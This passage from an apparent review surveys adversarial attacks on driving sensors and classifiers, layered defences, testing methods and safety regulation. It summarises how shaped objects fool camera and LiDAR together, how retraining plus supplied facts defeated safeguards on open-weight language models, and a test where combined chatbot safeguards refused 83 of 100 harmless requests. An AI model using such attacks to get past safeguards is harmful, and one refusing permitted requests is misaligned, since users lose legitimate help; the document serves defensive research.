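Changing an object's shape can fool a camera and LiDAR at once, although vehicles combine the two on the assumption that an attacker cannot do this. The assumption is reasonable for a sticker, which changes an object's colour but not its shape. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for slight dents that hid a traffic cone from both sensors. They could do this because a dent changes both how the cone looks to a camera and how it reflects laser pulses.

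The team had full knowledge of the software in two open-source driving systems and hid objects from them in more than 90% of trials on recorded road scenes. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The evidence from physical tests is weaker. A 3D-printed object went undetected by a real car's LiDAR in 107 of 108 frames, but the team tested both sensors together only in a miniature setup, where the attack worked at 17 to 18 of 20 positions.

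The simulated attack in *Cross-Modal Phantom* makes both sensors report an object that does not exist, and it succeeded in 85.5% of 400 scenes. It would be harder to carry out on a road than the dented cone attack, because its two signals would have to be synchronised to within tens of milliseconds, while the cone only has to be put in place.

The rule for combining sensors determines which of these attacks is easier. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of hiding a real object from any one sensor and a 10% chance of making it detect a fake one, and the sensors fail independently. A car that brakes if either of two sensors reports an obstacle misses a hidden object 1% of the time but brakes for a fake one 19% of the time. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, it misses a hidden object 19% of the time and brakes for a fake one 1% of the time. With three sensors and a majority vote, both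 rates are 2.8%. No combining rule helps against a single object that fools every sensor.

### Combinations that have held up better

Researchers have combined adversarial training with an option to reject suspicious inputs since at least 2019, according to *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023). The training should force attackers to make larger changes, which a detector can notice more easily. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), Yun, Masukawa and colleagues tested a detector that looks for sudden jumps in the signals passing through a network. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, robust accuracy was 20.7% to 23.4% with an ordinary classifier and 93.3% to 93.6% with an adversarially trained one.

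That is the best result for a combination in this literature, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the detector. Measuring that would require testing the hardened classifier alone under the same attack. The figure is also far above the 73.71% achieved by the best hardened CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, and Tramèr's theorem is a reason for other teams to attack the combination before anyone relies on it.

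Combining two defences can also improve performance on one task and reduce it on another. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a pair of defences for cameras that inspect factory products. Under attack, one of them alone was best at detecting whether a product had a defect, but the pair was better at showing where the defect was, which the factory needs to know to repair it.

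Outside perception systems, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that two defences can cover each other's weaknesses. They wanted to keep language models with public weights from helping with biological weapons. One defence removed relevant text from the training data. The other, circuit-breaking, altered the trained model to scramble its internal signals on the subject. Models trained on filtered data resisted long retraining on the missing material but could still use facts supplied in the prompt. Circuit-breaking blocked the use of supplied facts, but retraining soon undid it. Together, the two defences resisted several kinds of attack better than either did alone. No model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the facts, because retraining removed the only defence against supplied facts.

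A certified layer is easier to reason about because its guarantee does not depend on the other layers failing independently. If a certificate covers 60% of road signs against a patch of a given size, at most 40% can fail against any such patch. This bound holds only if no later layer can overrule a certified answer. If a detector could reject one, an attacker could turn a correct answer into a refusal.

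### What makes layers different in kind

Two neural networks that examine the same image are different products but not very different layers, since whatever alters the image reaches both. Layers differ in kind if they use other sensors, other physical principles or other information:

- A radar measures distance from radio echoes, so paint and projected light do not affect it.
- A braking monitor applies the laws of motion to a distance and a speed. Nobody trained it on images, so it has no learned patterns to exploit.
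- A stored map or an earlier observation contains information from before the attack, which the attacker may be unable to change.

Differences between defences add protection only if the same attack cannot defeat them all. Cao and colleagues' cone defeated two sensors that work on different principles, because both sensors respond to shape.

Tsai and colleagues' design also adds differences over time by periodically changing a vehicle's software and settings, so an attack prepared for one configuration may not work on the next. This should help against attacks tuned closely to one model, but less against attacks that transfer to other models. Objects that Cao and colleagues designed to fool one way of combining camera and LiDAR data fooled others about 75% of the time.

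### What each layer costs

When defences run one after another, their delays add up. Three 50-millisecond checks take 150 milliseconds in total, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3 m, so its braking monitor has to act 3 m earlier.

False alarms add up too. If any layer can trigger a response and each raises one false alarm in 100 hours, three layers raise up to three. Combining layers can also cause false alarms that none of them raises alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. When the safeguards ran separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them. When they ran together, they refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Some of the safeguards rewrote the request or changed how the chatbot answered, so the others were checking different text than in the separate tests.

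A single badly chosen layer can make the system it protects unusable. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested two defences that look for adversarial patches on road signs. One partly stopped the attack but left the system detecting only 4% of normal signs. The other kept detection of normal signs at 97% but gave the weakest protection. Choosing a defence by reputation is also risky. In adaptive tests for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the patch defence PAD remained effective, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass.

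Combining two defences can also cause failures that neither would cause alone. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a repair method that takes an image a detector has flagged as adversarial and attacks it again, which tends to push it back to the right class. If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary image, the repair can turn it into an adversarial example. The detector in that study wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

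### A stack for detecting obstacles

The table outlines a stack of defences from earlier sections for a car with a camera, LiDAR and radar. It leaves out certificates for the camera because the ones covered earlier were mostly for classifiers, which name an object but don't locate it.

| Layer | Attacks it should stop | Attacks it lets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained camera detector | Faint changes, and patches or clothing like those in its training | Unfamiliar kinds of change | Errors on ordinary images |
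| Check that objects move like their class | A car labelled as a pedestrian, or the reverse | Objects the camera never detects; deception kept up over many frames | False alarms |
| Comparison with LiDAR | Stickers, prints and projected patterns | Objects shaped to fool both sensors; matching false signals | Dependence on exact alignment of the sensors |
| Braking monitor using radar | Obstacles hidden from camera and LiDAR | Obstacles that reflect radar poorly; attacks on the radar | Unnecessary braking |
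| Graded fallback | Harm from attacks that another layer has noticed | Attacks that raise no alarm | Stops that an attacker can provoke |

The fallback determines how much harm follows once another layer has raised an alarm. It detects nothing itself, so it should not count as another factor in the multiplication.

How much protection combined defences give depends on the attack. Suppose a sticker hides an obstacle from the camera half the time, LiDAR misses 1% of those obstacles, and the radar monitor fails on 10% of what remains. The car then hits the obstacle in 0.05% of attacks. Now suppose the attacker uses an object that hides from the camera and LiDAR together 90% of the time, and the radar monitor still fails on 10% of those cases. The car then hits the object in 9% of attacks, and another check on the camera's output would not lower that rate.

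Almost all the protection in the second case comes from the radar monitor. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the automatic emergency brakes of popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. At that failure rate, 54% of attacks would end in a collision. A manufacturer with money for one improvement should therefore spend it on the layer that has the least in common with the others, even if another layer has a worse score.

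### How to test whether a stack beats its best layer

A convincing experiment would compare the whole stack with its best single layer, under attacks of equal effort and at the same cost to ordinary driving:

1. Fix the stack, the threat model and the acceptable rate of false alarms before the attacks begin.
2. Attack each layer alone with a method designed for it, and find the best one.
3. Retune that layer alone until it raises as many false alarms as the whole stack. Otherwise the stack may win only because it is stricter.
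4. Attack the whole stack with an objective that includes every layer, much as *Learning to Verify* (2026) advises for single detectors. Start from the attacks that beat the single layers, and allow at least as much computing time.
5. Count collisions as well as wrong answers, with some of the attacks on physical objects.

Testers need a large sample to compare several defences with one. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% failure rate from a 10% one, they need to run about 700 independent attacks on each system, or somewhat fewer if both systems face the same scenes.

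To decide which layers to keep, testers usually remove one and see how much worse the stack does. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) shows that this can be misleading, because the result depends on whether the inputs that the missing layer would have judged are now let through, blocked or sent elsewhere. In a gateway that screens the actions of language models, that choice and the definition of a block together changed one component's apparent contribution 56-fold. The paper recommends also replacing the layer with a dummy that always gives the same verdict. If the stack does as well with a dummy that always answers "safe", the test gives no evidence that the real layer stops anything. None of the 19 layered defences that the paper examined had been tested this way.

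## What evidence is enough to put a system into service?

After testing its defences, a manufacturer has to convince itself, and usually a regulator, that the results are good enough to start selling the system. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Much of the evidence is failure rates. If a car detects every one of 30,000 randomly chosen stop signs, its maker can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000.

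That inference works only if the signs in the test resemble the signs the car will meet. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that a test result carries over only when the training data, the test data and the inputs met in service are independent samples from the same distribution. An attacker deliberately breaks this condition by showing the camera a sign on which it fails. The rate in service then has two parts:

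failure rate = (1 − a) × p + a × q

Here p is the share of ordinary signs that the car misses, a is the share of all signs that attackers have altered, and q is the share of altered signs that the car misses. Suppose p is one in 10,000 and q is 40%. If attackers have altered one sign in 1,000, the car misses about five signs in 10,000, which is five times the tested rate. If they have altered one in 100, it misses about 41 in 10,000.

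Tests on ordinary signs measure only *p*. Laboratory attacks give a lower limit for *q*, because somebody may find a better attack. Nobody can measure *a* before launch, and it could rise suddenly if somebody posted a working sticker design online.

Traditional certification also relies on analysing every path through a program. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) explains that this fails for neural networks because they often have millions of intermediate values, none with a clear meaning of its own, and too many combinations to enumerate.

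### Showing resistance within a threat model

One answer is to limit q. Willers and colleagues, who work on automated driving at Bosch, want each manufacturer to choose a threat model for its product, justify the choice, and deploy a defence that works within it. They offer no default model. For cars, they would probably disregard attacks that change pixels after the camera has recorded them, because the attacker would have to get into each vehicle's electronics, whereas a sticker on a sign affects every car that passes. A detector needs its own argument, because attackers can target it too.

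This approach gives an assessor a claim to check. For example, the certified defence for German road signs limits q, the share of altered signs that are missed, to at most 40% for patches of a stated size on similar signs. If attackers alter no more than one sign in 4,000, attacks will cause misses on at most one sign in 10,000. The safety case then depends on how common attacks are and on attackers using patches no bigger than the stated size.

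Neither the research nor the engineering gives a natural threshold for approving a system. Willers and colleagues call it an open question when a safety concern is "sufficiently mitigated", and hope that standards will eventually supply the thresholds. They also warn that the usual metrics count all errors equally. A car travelling at 30 km/h is penalized as much for missing a pedestrian 500 m away as for missing one directly in front of it. Robust accuracy has the same flaw. A useful threshold would count only objects close enough to matter, and would treat missing an object in several consecutive frames as worse than missing it in one.

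### Leaving the model out of the safety argument

Another answer is to rest the safety case on parts that engineers can verify, such as a braking monitor with its own radar. The manufacturer then doesn't have to prove anything about the network's answers, but attackers can still weaken the argument by making the monitor act more often:

accident rate = how often the monitor has to act × how often it fails when it acts

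Suppose the model's ordinary mistakes force the monitor to brake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails once in 1,000 attempts. The system then crashes once in a million hours. If attackers fool the model once every 10 hours, the rate rises to one crash in 10,000 hours, even though the monitor is as reliable as before. Attackers would also look for situations in which the monitor fails. Hardening the model therefore still helps, because it reduces how often the system depends on the monitor.

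Some tasks have no independent check of this kind. The laws of motion can show that a car is about to hit something, but no comparable law shows whether a scan contains a tumour. A radiologist usually does that check, but the hospital may have bought the software to save radiologists' time.

### Accepting some risk and watching for attacks

A third group would launch the system once the remaining risk is low enough, then monitor it and correct weaknesses as they appear. Safety law in several countries already works this way. It requires operators to reduce a risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act's duties to this approach.

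The main advantage of monitoring a system in service is that it can deal with attacks that no threat model included. However, people may get hurt before the manufacturer learns about an attack, and this approach works only if somebody recognises what happened. It is therefore a reasonable supplement to a sound braking monitor in a car, but a poor substitute for one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

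*Article 15* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their technical protection must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" adversarial examples, poisoned training data and other attacks.

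The rule covers both hardening and mitigation. Hardening is a way to prevent attacks, and retraining can help resolve them, while detection, response and control are mitigation in the narrow sense. The article also allows manufacturers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't mention adaptive attackers, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

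No manufacturer has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and safety components of critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

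The article will not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the July amendment, machinery. The Act instead works through each product's own safety law. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. For machinery, it must add matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. It must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws, such as those for medical devices, already protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act.

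### The standards that will define "appropriate"

European standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice, because a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282, groups measures against adversarial attacks under the same five verbs as the Act. It has separate clauses on adversarial testing, the attacker's assumed knowledge and acceptance criteria. It does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the manufacturer can use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

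Whether a product passes can depend on how much the attacker is assumed to know. For example, the digit classifier with an eleventh class caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the extra class, but none by someone who did. With a pass mark of 95%, it would pass the first test and fail the second.

How an attack is defined also affects what gets tested. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits faint noise better than a conspicuous sticker. Its broader definition of "model evasion" covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A tester who focused on the narrower definition could miss the printed patterns and projected light that have misled real machines.

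CEN-CENELEC sent this draft to its members for comment in May 2026. To save time, the standards bodies have decided to skip the final vote on some AI standards if the public consultation goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will then deal with comments in the next version, so a weakness that a reviewer finds in the testing clause could remain in the first edition. The standard on accuracy and robustness is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, dates that standard's draft to January 2027 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*.

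### Guidance for safety functions

An older international document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, starts from safety engineering instead of cybersecurity. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. It first classifies AI by its role, as the table shows with examples from a car.

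| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A network that triggers the emergency brakes |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A model that checks the brakes for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the system | A tool that helps to design the braking software |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | A driving model whose mistakes make a separate braking monitor act |
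| D | Isolated from the safety function | A voice assistant |

A second scale has three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody knew a sufficient set of methods for Class III when the report appeared. The report expects deep-learning models to fall into Class II or III. A network in Class III is therefore suitable only for level D, where the system's safety doesn't depend on it. This restriction is similar to leaving the model out of the safety argument, but stricter, because a driving model behind a braking monitor is at level C and still needs its own evidence.

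The report advises engineers to work out how an adversarial attack would affect safety before choosing countermeasures. It sometimes allows them to omit protection if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers, as when an owner who tampered with a machine could endanger nobody else. Its countermeasures include adversarial training and ways of cleaning the input, and a later chapter covers backup systems, supervisors that keep behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy.

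The report recommends an adaptive test in only one case, when engineers use input transformations as a defence. They should test the defence against an attack that averages over the possible transformations, the technique that defeated many randomised defences. However, the report also describes random resizing and padding as effective, even though Athalye and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of that defence to zero in 2018. Its only caveat is that such methods are not always sufficient. It suggests measuring robustness directly, for example as the radius within which a model's answer stays the same, but leaves the required radius to each product's safety case.

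A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn some of this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI. The series is not finished, and the comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

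### Cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plant

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to build a safety argument for AI in road vehicles. It extends two older standards, one on faults in electronics and one on systems that work as designed but still handle a situation incorrectly.

In a 2020 roadmap, the European aviation regulator EASA foresaw AI assistance for crews by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Valentin describes EASA's early guidance as a combination of analysing trustworthiness, controlling how developers train a model and select its data, making the model's behaviour explainable, and reducing the remaining safety risk. In 2022 the US regulator, the FAA, published an assessment of a network that uses a single camera to guide a light aircraft to a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's position and the uncertainty of that estimate,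 so the rest of the system can discount a poor one. An attacker may be able to make a wrong estimate look certain, so ordinary test flights would not be enough to validate the uncertainty estimate.

Medical devices provide the clearest public record of an approval. Valentin notes that the first device to make screening decisions by itself using machine learning was approved in 2018. The device, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 patients, it detected 87% of cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the other patients. These figures come from ordinary patients, so they correspond to p in the formula above. They would be enough if nobody had a reason to alter the photographs, but they give no estimate of q. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since paid more attention to attacks, and its draft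 guidance of January 2025 lists model evasion among the threats that AI device makers should consider.

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued joint principles in December 2025 for using AI in power stations, factories and waterworks. The principles lean towards mitigation, recommending that people stay involved in decisions and that systems have fail-safes so that an AI failure does not stop critical operations. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. None of these sector documents sets a minimum robust accuracy.

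### Changing a model after approval

Any argument that relies on monitoring also needs a way to install a corrected model. Willers and colleagues suggest collecting unfamiliar inputs from vehicles, retraining and validating the model at a data centre, then sending the new version to cars over the air or installing it in a workshop. They prefer this to letting each car learn as it drives, because a car has little computing power to validate what it has learned. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly reserves learning during operation for level D. It also warns that training data added to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another.

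European law will require manufacturers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The July 2026 amendment dropped the plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Manufacturers will therefore have some freedom to decide how hard to look for attacks.

The amendment may also discourage repairs. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A scanner first sold in July 2028 could stay on sale for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If regulators count retraining against a new attack as a significant design change, a manufacturer that fixes a weakness will have to meet the full requirements and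 will face more work than one that leaves it alone.

The FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to the model and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could allow retraining on stronger versions of known attacks, provided the new model still passes every earlier test. A plan for unforeseen attacks would be harder to write, because the manufacturer has to describe the change and its test before anyone has seen the attack.
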